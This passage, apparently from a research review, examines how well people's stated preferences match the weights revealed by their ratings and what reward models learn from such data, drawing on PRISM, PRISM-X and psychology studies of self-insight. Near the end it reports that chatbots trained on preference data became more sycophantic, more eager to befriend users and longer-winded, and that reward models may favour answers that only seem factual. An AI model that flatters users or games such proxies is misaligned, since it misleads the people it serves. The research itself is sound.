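If people form their preferences on the spot, we would expect those preferences to vary between occasions even when the question stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had rated nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, 36% differed by that much, though the matched prompts were less similar.

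In 44 of the PRISM cases, a person gave clashing ratings to exactly the same prompt and response. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues class 57% of the 44 cases, including this one, as "non-attitudes", or answers from people with no real opinion. They class another 32% as constructed preferences, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Such an answer might seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These percentages are shares of the inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. A reward model also probably loses little if judges have no opinion about greetings.

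Judges' inconsistency would matter more if it skewed ratings in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the judges rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent judges reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of this pattern may arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

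Keswani and colleagues collected more systematic data. In their kidney study, 404 people completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 choices between patients described by eight cues, such as years of life gained and past crimes. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had found rates of 10–18% for controversial cases in smaller studies.

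The researchers also fitted a separate regression to each person's choices in each session, to see whether the weights had changed. Agreement between a person's models fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Some people gradually put more weight on their most important cue, perhaps because they were working out what they thought or getting tired. But each regression estimated eight weights from only 60 choices, so the estimates would vary somewhat even if a person's weights never changed.

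In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold their choices between AI responses. Fifty participants picked the better of two responses and then explained why. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One had picked an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". This shows that people don't remember or defend their choices well, but it doesn't show that the choices had no basis. Some explanations even fitted the original choice better than the response on the page.

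### Averaging over occasions

But a judge can be inconsistent and still have stable weights. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a judge with fixed weights still gives inconsistent answers, most often when two options are close. Such a judge would depart from the usual answer 20% of the time if one option led by 1.4 points, and 6% of the time if it led by about 2.8. Fixed weights plus random error would therefore produce the rates that Keswani and colleagues found. They also found that people changed their answers more often on pairs that were close under their own fitted weights. And 55 of the 404 people had less stable answers than the typical participant but more stable models, so their choices varied around a fairly steady policy.

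Random error of this kind averages out over many choices. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who prefers A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu reversed half of them, the labels contained no information about preferences, but the model's scores still had a correlation of 0.39 with length. A reward model will therefore end up with some weights even if judges have none.

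Averaging repeated judgments doesn't remove the effect of how the question is asked. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed an interview with a student who had judged two bets three times each. He chose the safer bet every time, but he bid 400 points for it each time and 500, 650 and 550 for the riskier one. More repetitions would only have confirmed this reversal. He seems to have had two stable sets of weights, one for each kind of question, much as the Irish GPs weighted the same cues differently when judging severity and future disability.

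This objection is stronger against the idea that judges have true weights than against the claim that reward models recover revealed ones. A model trained on side-by-side choices could still recover the weights judges use in those choices. Those weights may even be the better ones to have, since the expert judges of aesthetics in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) agreed with one another more when they compared pairs than when they rated items singly. But a chatbot's users usually see one answer at a time. A developer who trains a chatbot on the reward model's scores assumes that the weights carry over from comparing two answers to reading one, and the research on preference reversals gives reason to doubt that.

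## Whether judges really lack insight into their own weights

Whether a reward model learns stated or revealed weights matters only if the two differ, and psychologists have argued for almost fifty years about how poor people's insight into their own weights is.

### Plausible reasons and real causes

The best-known case against self-insight comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*. They argued that people explain their own judgments by working out which influences seem plausible, much as a stranger would, rather than by observing the causes. On this account, people are often right about themselves, but only when the real cause is also a plausible one.

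In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop picked the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The four pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. People also reported influences that had no effect. Students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, either with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact.

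An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows came closer to policy capturing. Women read a job application in which the researchers varied five facts, such as whether the applicant had excellent grades or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced them. Other women, who had not read the application, predicted how such facts would influence them. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects, and the outsiders' predictions correlated at 0.98. For likability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' were no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups had relied on the same shared theories, which are accurate for intelligence.

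These correlations compare group averages for just five facts, so they cannot show whether the women whom a fact influenced most also reported the most influence. Smith and Miller reanalysed the data in 1978 and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also complained that no evidence could refute Nisbett and Wilson's position as stated, and suggested asking instead under what conditions people have access. Nisbett and Wilson had warned that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't use their studies to estimate how often people are wrong in general.

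Newell and Shanks raise a different objection to the stockings study in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They suggest that shoppers looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. Because the stockings were identical, a shopper following this rule would choose the pair on the far right, and would be correct to say "I chose on quality". Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. Nobody would say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that person. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, which is what people can introspect on.

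This is a good defence of the shoppers, though nobody asked them whether they had followed such a rule. It helps the developer of a reward model less, because a model trained on the shoppers' choices and given the position of each pair would score pairs on the right higher, whatever rule the shoppers used. Similarly, judges who truthfully report choosing the more useful AI response could still make choices that train a reward model to score longer responses higher.

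### Recognising one's own policy

A judge could also know their own weights but be bad at putting numbers on them, since most people have never divided 100 points among a dozen cues. Reilly and Doherty tried an easier task, first in 1989 and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (Reilly and Doherty, 1992). They captured students' policies in the usual way, then showed each student a set of policies, written out as weights, and asked them to find their own.

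Newell and Shanks recount that the students did far better than previous research had suggested, and that Reilly and Doherty wrote of an "astonishing degree of insight". Yet the students' stated weights had only the usual poor to moderate correlations with their revealed weights. The revealed weights also predicted new judgments better than the stated weights did for almost every student. Some students said they had recognised their stated weights by remembering particular numbers they had written down.

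In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), Harries and colleagues made that kind of memory less useful by going back to 32 family doctors ten months after the doctors had judged 130 hypothetical patients. Each doctor saw 12 bar charts of revealed weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they prescribed. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. With a second set of charts, which showed the weights that doctors had stated, they picked their own 50% of the time.

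The doctors recognised weights that a regression had found in their decisions about as often as weights they had written down themselves. This suggests that some of their apparent lack of self-insight comes from how researchers ask for weights. It doesn't show that the doctors knew their weights in detail, because they still missed their own chart about half the time, and a doctor could find the right one by knowing a single distinctive fact, such as relying unusually heavily on cholesterol level.

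Interviews may also work better than points. Newell and Shanks describe a 2000 study in which Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to draw out the policies of 19 flight instructors. For 12 of them, the policy from the interview predicted their judgments better than the regression weights did. Stated weights nearly always predict judgments less well than regression weights.

The regression can also be wrong. Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that a test of self-insight involves two attempts to describe a judge, one by a statistician and one by the judge, and either can go wrong. Rakow once used a formula in place of a judge. The formula used seven cues to estimate applicants' chances of getting a university place, but the standard regression on its estimates detected only five. A person who had correctly claimed to use all seven would have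 appeared to exaggerate.

### Learning new cues in the laboratory

Nobody knows exactly how a doctor or stockbroker acquired their weights, so some psychologists teach people a new task and study how they learn it. They want to know whether people learn explicitly, gaining knowledge they can report, or implicitly, gaining knowledge that affects their judgments but that they can't put into words.

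In a 2003 study by Evans and colleagues, participants predicted fictional candidates' suitability for a job from their scores on several ability tests. Some tests counted in a candidate's favour, some counted against, and some were irrelevant. Participants made 80 to 100 predictions with feedback and 40 without, then rated the relevance of each test from 1 to 7. In one experiment, changing the number of tests, or whether they counted for or against a candidate, had large effects on how well people predicted but no effect on how well their ratings separated relevant tests from irrelevant ones. In two of the three versions of the task, the ratings did not reliably separate them. Evans and colleagues concluded that both explicit and implicit processes had affected the judgments, and that experts show only moderate self-insight because people have partial access to what determines their judgments.

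Newell and Shanks think the design made people look more ignorant than they were. Participants gave their ratings after 40 predictions without feedback. They also did three different tasks in a session, all with tests labelled A to F, so they could easily have mixed up the tests.

Lagnado and colleagues avoided the delay in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning* (2006) by asking participants after every prediction how much they had relied on each cue. They compared these ratings with a "rolling" regression, which estimates revealed weights from a moving window of recent predictions. Both measures distinguished strong cues from weak ones fairly early in the task, and people's ratings correlated strongly with their revealed weights. Giving the ratings did not change how accurately people predicted. In a later experiment, Speekenbrink and Shanks changed how useful the cues were partway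 through. People adjusted their predictions, and their reports of which cues they relied on changed to match.

Other results are more mixed. Rolison and colleagues found in 2011 that people with more working memory did better when some cues counted against an outcome, but not when all the relevant cues counted in its favour. They took this to mean that people were thinking deliberately in the first case and learning implicitly in the second. Newell and Shanks reply that people's explicit knowledge followed the same pattern, so it could explain performance in both cases.

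Kemény (2014), in *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization*, had children predict sun or rain from geometric shapes. After each prediction, they said whether they had guessed, used intuition, thought they knew the answer, remembered it or known a rule. By the last of four blocks, they beat chance when they reported a memory or a rule, but not when they reported a guess or intuition. This looks like explicit learning, but the analysis covered only 15 children who had real patterns to learn. It also tested whether they were aware of knowing something, not whether they knew their weights.

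In a commentary published with the review, Evans accuses Newell and Shanks of presuming that every decision is conscious until someone proves otherwise. He says the same evidence would favour unconscious influences if the presumption were reversed. He is right that the burden of proof affects how one reads these experiments. But someone training a reward model only needs to know how far stated weights are from revealed ones, not which influences are conscious. The experiments largely agree that people describe their weights fairly well if they report them promptly and have only a few clearly labelled cues to think about, and less well after a delay or a change of task.

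### Choosing homes and films

The strongest recent evidence of self-insight comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited samples of American adults online that matched the national population by age, race and gender. Each person made 100 choices, either between two hypothetical rental homes or between two real films. A table described both options on nine cues, such as a home's size and the traffic nearby, or a film's plot and dialogue. People who chose between films later had to watch the trailer of one they had picked, so their choices had a small real consequence.

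Participants had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each cue, on a 100-point scale from not at all to "It completely determined my choices". They also said which direction they preferred on each cue.

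Most earlier studies assumed that everyone adds up weighted cues. Morris and colleagues allowed for three shortcuts. A person might use only the most important cue, might give equal weight to every cue they use, or might consider which option is better on each cue but not by how much. These combine into six methods of choosing: three kinds of weights (graded, equal or all on one cue), each with or without the third shortcut. The researchers fitted models of these methods to each person's choices to estimate the weights that best explained the choices and the probability that the person had used each method. When they tested the procedure on simulated people, it recovered the weights and methods they had built in. Only 40% of the real participants used the full weighted sum.

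The table shows how closely each person's stated weights matched their fitted weights. The third column gives the average correlation between the two, and the fourth gives the same average without people who used only one cue.

| Choices | People | Average correlation | Without single-cue users | Named their method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same pairs for everyone | 237 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 35% |
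| Homes, new pairs for each person | 251 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 36% |
| Films | 235 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 47% |

By chance, about 17% of people would have named the right method. The agreement on weights is high by the standards of this research, especially for homes. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single cue, which is easy to report accurately, but excluding them lowered the correlations only slightly.

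Morris and colleagues also repeated Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with outsiders, but in a way that favored the observers. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made and earned a bonus for describing that person's weights and method accurately. The participants had no such bonus. Their stated weights still matched their actual weights better than the observers' did, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Common theories about what people want in a home can't explain that advantage. The participants might have used other private knowledge, such as memories of past choices, although people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

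These results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation between stated and fitted weights. Their average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty were furthest off at 0.32. Only three predicted 0.80, and none went higher. The group also expected 36% of participants to identify their method, which was almost exactly right. Judgment researchers seem to have relied a little too heavily on the older findings, at least about weights.

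### Why the findings conflict

These studies differ in whether anyone named the cues for the judge. Morris and colleagues showed people nine labelled cues 100 times and then asked about the same nine. In the stockings study, position wasn't labelled as a cue. Morris and colleagues accept that cues may be harder to notice when a choice isn't presented in a table. Labels don't guarantee good insight, however, because the doctors Harries studied also had labelled cues and overrated several of them.

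People who compare AI responses are mostly in the same position as the stocking shoppers. They see two passages of text, with no list of features to consider, such as length, tone or bold type. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, judges explaining their choices will give too much credit to accuracy, which is a good reason to prefer an answer, and too little to length or to which response came first. A form that asks judges to rate accuracy, clarity and length separately would make the task more like choosing homes from a table, but it might also change how they choose.

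Familiarity seems to matter less than one might expect. In the study of homes and films, experience didn't improve accuracy. Nisbett and Wilson noticed that clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had at least some idea of their own weights, but attributed this to training. Experts learn explicit rules about what should count, so they could recite reasonable weights before judging any cases. Judges of AI responses often have written instructions and could likewise recite those, but the weights they stated would be accurate only if they also followed the instructions.

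The number of cues people use probably matters more. Reporting how one balanced six considerations is much harder than reporting that only size mattered. AI responses differ in many ways at once, and the decisive difference can be an error in one pair and a refusal in the next. Newell and Shanks give the example of a doctor who treats high blood pressure and excess weight as interchangeable signs because real patients tend to have both. In artificial cases that separate the two, the doctor might rely sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, and later call both very important, while a regression gives each only a moderate weight. Reilly and Doherty found better agreement when they kept the cues' natural correlations. Real pairs of AI responses also keep these correlations, so judges might seem more insightful with them than with artificial pairs.

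#### Inconsistency

Inconsistent judgments can hide good self-insight. In the standard formula for the effect of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of revealed weights)

Reliability here is the correlation researchers would get if they measured the same weights twice. If a judge has perfect self-insight, but the reliabilities are 0.6 for the stated weights and 0.8 for the revealed ones, the observed correlation between the two will average only about 0.69. Stated weights are especially vulnerable to measurement error because judges usually state them once, while researchers estimate revealed weights from every judgment.

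Judgments of AI responses are often inconsistent. In Wu's experiment with swapped responses, participants agreed with the existing labels in the HH-RLHF data on 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%. Some of that disagreement reflects real differences in taste between people, but in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* some participants changed their own judgments within three days. A low correlation between stated and revealed weights for AI responses would therefore be weak evidence of poor self-insight, unless researchers had also measured how reliable both sets of weights were.

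#### The measure of agreement

A correlation also depends on which cues the researcher includes. For the invented judge, the correlation between the stated weights (60, 30 and 10) and the revealed weights (30, 20 and 50) is −0.56, which looks like a complete lack of insight. If the researcher adds six cues that the judge ignores and knows to be irrelevant, such as the font, both weights are zero for each added cue and the correlation rises to 0.58, although the judge is just as wrong about length as before.

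Morris and colleagues checked whether irrelevant cues had inflated the correlations. When they left out cues that people said they had hardly used, the average correlations were still 0.75 and 0.80 for homes and 0.51 for films. When they kept only each person's three most heavily weighted cues, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films. Irrelevant cues therefore don't explain the good results for homes, but for films, people were noticeably less accurate about how their main reasons compared with one another. A reward model has to get that comparison right when accuracy and length favour different responses.

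#### Single choices and general habits

Morris and colleagues asked people to describe a pattern across 100 choices, while Wu asked them to explain one choice at a time. In Wu's experiment, 39 of the 50 participants missed all four swaps, and their explanations for responses they hadn't chosen were as long as their genuine ones and took about as long to write. A fluent reason for one choice is therefore poor evidence that the judge knows what caused it. But someone could forget which of two answers they picked and still know that they usually prefer short ones. Developers who want stated weights might do better to ask for them after a long session of comparisons than to infer them from the reasons given for each pair.

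Developers couldn't easily select judges with good self-insight in advance. Individual accuracy in the study of homes and films ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the traits that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it. Those traits included reasoning ability, attention and people's own ratings of how well they understood themselves. To check a particular judge's stated weights, a developer would have to compare them with weights estimated from that judge's actual judgments.

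## What people say they want from AI responses and what they reward

Most research on self-insight concerns patients, companies or homes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and colleagues instead compared what people say they want from AI responses with what they reward. They used PRISM, the dataset in which some people gave conflicting ratings to the same reply.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected the data for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* in late 2023 from 1,500 people recruited online. Participants first used sliders to rate how important various qualities were in an AI system, such as producing "factual and informative responses". Seven of these criteria came up again later: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints and fit with the participant's own values.

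Most participants then had about six conversations with chatbots. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. After each conversation, participants rated their favourite opening answer on the seven criteria, said how much each criterion had mattered in choosing it, and wrote comments. They had no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so they could not simply repeat a developer's instructions as their own priorities.

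Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 opening answers from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people. Many participants placed several criteria near the top of the importance scale. Average importance was 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, but only 54 for fit with one's values. Chen and colleagues therefore converted each person's seven ratings into relative priorities by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation.

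### Comparing answers to the same prompt

To estimate revealed weights, Chen and colleagues used software to measure 12 cues in every answer. Seven were rough stand-ins for the criteria in the survey. The stand-in for factuality, for instance, was the number of figures and capitalised words per 100 words, and the one for safety was the number of cautionary phrases. The other five had no counterpart in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive tone, phrases that praise or reassure the user, and refusals or disclaimers such as "as an AI". The regression was

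rating = a(conversation) + w₁ × cue₁ + … + w₁₂ × cue₁₂ + m(model) + p(position) + error

The term a(conversation) is a separate constant for each conversation. It absorbs whatever the answers to one prompt share, such as a difficult question or a generous rater. Someone who rates four answers 40, 50, 60 and 90 therefore provides the same information as someone who rates them 10, 20, 30 and 60. The other two constants account for the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position on the screen. Without m(model), a model that wrote long and accurate answers could make length look more important than it was.

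Length had the largest weight. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others was rated 5.56 points higher. Relevance to the prompt, the stand-in for helpfulness, added 3.69 points, and lists and headings added 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers lowered ratings by 2.14 points, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference. The five cues missing from the survey explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven stand-ins did. All 12, together with model identity and position, explained only about a quarter of the variation within conversations.

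These weights don't show that people like padding. The models had instructions to stay within about 50 words, and a hard limit cut off 12.9% of the answers mid-sentence. At that length, an extra sentence may well contain something useful. Some participants had asked for "short" or "concise" answers in a free-text box in the survey, but wanting short answers in general is compatible with preferring 70 words to 40.

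### Three ways to measure a criterion

Chen and colleagues then tested whether people who said a criterion was important also gave it more weight in their ratings. They let each weight depend on the person's relative priority:

weight = b + g × priority

The coefficient g measures how closely what people reward matches what they say they want. If g is 0, people who put factuality first reward it no more than people who put it last. If g is 1, a criterion's weight increases by one rating point when it moves up one standard deviation among a person's stated priorities.

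The answer depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the criterion. Besides the text stand-in, they tried a weighted combination of all 12 cues, fitted to predict how well people thought an answer met the criterion. They also tried the reputation of the model that wrote the answer, meaning how well other participants thought its answers met the criterion. Participants never saw these reputations. To keep the test fair, the researchers built the combinations and reputations from one half of the participants and applied them to the other half.

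| Measure | What it means for factuality | Average alignment, measures tested together | Average alignment, each tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stand-in | Figures and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Fitted combination | The mixture of cues that best predicts how factual an answer seems | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Reputation | How factual other people found the model's answers | 0.85 | 0.93 |

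People's stated priorities appear unrelated to their ratings when the criteria are measured with the text stand-ins. When models' reputations are used instead, people who cared relatively more about a criterion favoured models that others considered good at it. This alignment was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and fluency (1.43) and weakest for fit with one's values (0.17), perhaps because other people's opinions are a poor guide to whether an answer fits your own values.

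The difference between 0.00 and 0.85 held up in repeated random splits of the participants. The steady rise in the table is less certain, because the fitted combination did not differ significantly from either of the other measures after correction for multiple comparisons. Even the alignment of 0.85 is small compared with the 5.56 points for length.

### Requests and reasons

Participants' comments predicted how much weight they gave length better than their relative priorities among the seven criteria did. Chen and colleagues wrote rules to find requests in the comments, and detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points per standard deviation in these requests. The difference was 0.68 points when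 the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. Participants' relative priorities did not detectably predict the weight on length.

This is evidence that people have insight into their own use of a cue, though it comes mostly from people who wanted more detail. An independent coder also found that the rules missed about four requests in five. Surprisingly, requests had no detectable link with the weight people gave to length in the same conversation, possibly because people commented on the whole conversation, while the analysis used only their ratings of the opening answers.

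Participants' reasons for particular choices followed their impressions rather than the measured cues. When someone rated an answer one standard deviation higher on a criterion, they rated that criterion 0.55 standard deviations more important as a reason for choosing it. After controlling for these impressions, a one-standard-deviation increase in the answer's length was associated with a 0.026 standard deviation increase in importance, and the same increase in the text-based proxy with 0.013.

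Participants found longer answers more factual and informative, so length may have influenced some of these reasons. They also rated their favourite answer and their reasons one after the other, so the close match between the two may come partly from people repeating themselves. Developers who train reward models on such reasons would still have to measure length directly to find out how much it matters.

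### Stable differences that are hard to measure

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much the weights vary from person to person, after accounting for variation across each person's conversations. The average weight on length was 0.23 standard deviations of a person's own ratings, and the standard deviation between people was 0.17. If the weights follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of people have a weight between 0.06 and 0.40, and about 9% prefer shorter answers. Weights on four other cues, including refusals and formatting, also clearly differed between people.

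Yet the researchers could hardly tell how the weights differed from person to person. When they split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights from each half, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021.

These findings are compatible because half of a typical person's data is only three conversations, with about 11 rated answers. Chen and colleagues simulated participants whose weights varied as much as they had estimated for real participants, with the same number of conversations. The correlation between estimates from the two halves was only 0.044 for length, so about 96% of the variation in those estimates was noise. Doubling the simulated differences between people raised the correlation to at most 0.133 for any cue. With nearly 1,400 people, a statistical model can detect that weights vary more than noise would explain, even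 though each person's estimate is nearly useless. This conclusion depends partly on the model's assumptions, and a second method with fewer assumptions could not rule out that everyone gave length the same weight.

The noise also limits how much self-insight a test could detect from such short histories. If estimates from the two halves of each person's conversations correlate at 0.044, estimates from all of the conversations have a reliability of about 0.08. Even if everyone knew their own weights perfectly and stated them without error, this measurement error would limit the correlation across people between stated and revealed weights on length to about 0.29.

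Unsurprisingly, personal information hardly improved predictions. A pooled model that used the cues, the identity of the answering model and the answer's position ranked 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. The table shows how accuracy changed when Chen and colleagues added information about the individual.

| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add requests and other concrete comments | +0.13 |
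| Add the person's taste for particular models | +0.13 |
| Add stated priorities, with reputations | +0.02 |
| Add the person's own cue weights | −0.02 |
| Add reasons for other choices | −0.17 |
| Add stated priorities, with text cues | −0.23 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

A gain of 0.13 percentage points is one extra correct prediction in about 770 pairs. Several additions made predictions slightly worse, probably because the model fitted noise. The result for reputations shows that a statistically clear link between priorities and ratings can be almost useless for predicting what an individual will prefer.

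### Personalisation in two other studies

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up experiment, tested personalisation. It brought back 530 PRISM participants about two years later to compare four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. The first was a standard Llama model. The researchers had trained the second on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third on the same ratings with a learned code for each person. The fourth had a description of the user in its prompt.

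Participants chose the personalised model's opening answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, the standard model's 22.0% and the prompted model's 17.7%. After full conversations, they rated the personalised model 5.78 points above the standard one but only 1.46 points above the pooled one, so most of the benefit came from learning what people in general reward.

The personalised model's small advantage doesn't show that people want nearly the same things, because the model had to learn each person's tastes from the same short histories. It is still some comfort to developers who worry that pooling the preferences of people who disagree produces a model that suits nobody. People were also inconsistent within a single session. When they both rated and ranked four conversations, their top-rated conversation was also their top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time.

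Longer histories might help. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their reading habits and the qualities they valued, such as rich characters or an original style. Each reader then compared 100 pairs of short literary passages. A small neural reward model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8% accuracy on average. A model trained on majority votes predicted new majority votes with 67.7% accuracy. The best method that used the survey answers reached 62.4% for new choices by the same readers and 63.4% for choices by new readers.

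The gap between 75.8% and 62.4%, which seems to favour choices over statements, is probably too large. Chung and colleagues tested each neural model after every one of ten passes through the data and kept the best test result. If the ten versions had guessed independently, the best score on ten pairs would have averaged about 74%. Successive versions of a model are far from independent, so the real inflation must be smaller, but it could still be considerable. Without this advantage, a simple logistic regression on each reader's choices also reached about 62.4%.

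That doesn't show that statements are as good as choices either. The method that used the survey answers also learned a common set of weights from all the readers' choices, and Chung and colleagues don't report how well those weights would have done without the survey. Their cautious conclusion that the survey contained some relevant information is easier to defend than any precise comparison.

Fitting weights to individual judges produced only tiny gains in PRISM, but Movva and colleagues found that it helped predict preferences in the Community Alignment dataset, so the PRISM result may not generalize to other data.

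### Why stated and revealed weights differ

#### Poor self-insight

People may only partly know what they reward. In the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, for example, some people whose choices depended on very few cues said that more cues were relevant. Complete ignorance would be the simplest explanation, but it is hard to reconcile with the PRISM results, in which priorities matched reputations and requests matched the weight on length.

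People may also know what they want but have trouble putting it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 Americans choose between pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent given a person's earlier choices predicted 74% of their later ones, compared with 71% for an agent given only the instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions. But when an AI wrote the instructions, they worked about as well as the choices. Words could therefore convey these preferences, but people had trouble finding the right ones. Describing what makes a good chatbot answer is presumably harder, since lotteries have stated odds and prizes.

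Experience with AI doesn't seem to bring people's stated preferences closer to their choices. Chen and colleagues detected no difference in alignment between people who were familiar with language models and people who were not. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) found that how often people used AI did not predict how well their stated preferences matched their choices. The match was better among people who felt comfortable with AI, but their average correlation was only 0.113, compared with −0.550 for people who felt uncomfortable.

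#### Mismatched measurement

A second possibility, for which there is strong evidence, is that the researchers' cues don't measure what people mean by a criterion. Only two of the seven cues, those for fluency and diversity of viewpoints, were clearly related to people's impressions of the criterion they stood for. The number of figures and capitalised words had almost no connection with how factual an answer seemed. For five of the seven criteria, the cue most closely related to people's impressions was missing from the survey.

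Zero alignment with the stand-ins is therefore weak evidence that people lack self-insight, because someone who sincerely values factual answers has no reason to reward capital letters. The same problem could affect LiteraryTaste, where a reader who values "rich characters" may find little sign of them in a 150-word passage.

#### Aggregation

Reputations may also do better than text cues because each one averages many people's impressions, which removes much of the noise. The fitted combinations predicted new impressions only weakly. Some of the difference in alignment could therefore reflect reliability rather than a better match with what people mean.

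Another concern is that general quality could explain the result, because models that people considered factual also tended to seem helpful, fluent and creative. The average correlation between reputations on different criteria was 0.92. When Chen and colleagues paired each stated priority with the models' reputations on a different criterion, the average alignment fell from 0.93 to −0.06, so general quality alone can't explain the result. Alignment was still positive, at 0.29, after they removed each model's overall quality from its reputations. They could not rule out a selection effect, because participants gave impressions only of the answers they had liked best.

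#### Context

The weight a person gives a cue may change with the question. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, and people penalized refusals less on controversial topics. For most cues, weights varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, and an average priority can't capture that variation.

All four explanations could be partly right. Mismatched measurement is the most convincing explanation for the zero, though the data can't cleanly separate it from aggregation. Nobody varied the cues experimentally, so even the weight on length could partly reflect some other quality of longer answers. The models also date from 2023, and people who use newer chatbots see longer answers with fewer obvious defects. People's stated preferences may be fairly stable. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written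 in 2023 still reflected their preferences. But they saw their old statement before answering, and Wu's experiment with swapped responses showed that people readily endorse what they believe they said before.

### From people's ratings to reward models

The regressions by Chen and colleagues describe people's ratings, so they don't show what a neural reward model would learn from those ratings. *PEBS* trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on 21,474 PRISM pairs, and it correctly predicted 64.0% of the preferences of people who weren't in the training data. The simple pooled model reached 65.8%, but it was tested on a different set of pairs and had the advantage of data on which model wrote each answer. Even with similar accuracy, the two models may weight the criteria differently.

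LiteraryTaste also trained a neural reward model for each reader, but Chung and colleagues did not compare the models' weights with the weights the readers stated. They regressed the readers' choices on 13 literary features, such as suspense and vivid imagery, but did not do the same for the reward models' choices.

PRISM-X comes somewhat closer to showing what training picks up from ratings. Its method trains chatbots directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A model judge rated the trained chatbots as more sycophantic than the untrained ones and as trying harder to befriend the user. The trained chatbots also wrote longer answers. Participants rewarded all three tendencies when they judged the chatbots. This fits the view that models learn the weights revealed by people's choices, including some that people might not endorse. But changes in a chatbot's writing don't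 show how much each cue counts in a reward model's score, and training can exaggerate a small preference.

Anyone who tests a reward model's weights will face the same choice of measure as Chen and colleagues. If the researcher measured factuality by counting figures and capitalised words, a reward model that had learned to favour answers that seem factual could appear to give factuality no weight. If the researcher used people's impressions instead, the same model could appear to match a stated priority on factuality while rewarding confident errors. Distinguishing answers that are factual from those that only seem so requires checking whether they are true, which the PRISM analysis did not do.

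## Whether choices can reveal the weights at all

Very different weights can produce nearly the same choices, so researchers might not be able to tell from a judge's choices which weights the judge uses, even if they measured every cue perfectly. The same problem applies to reward models.

### Two scorers with opposite weights

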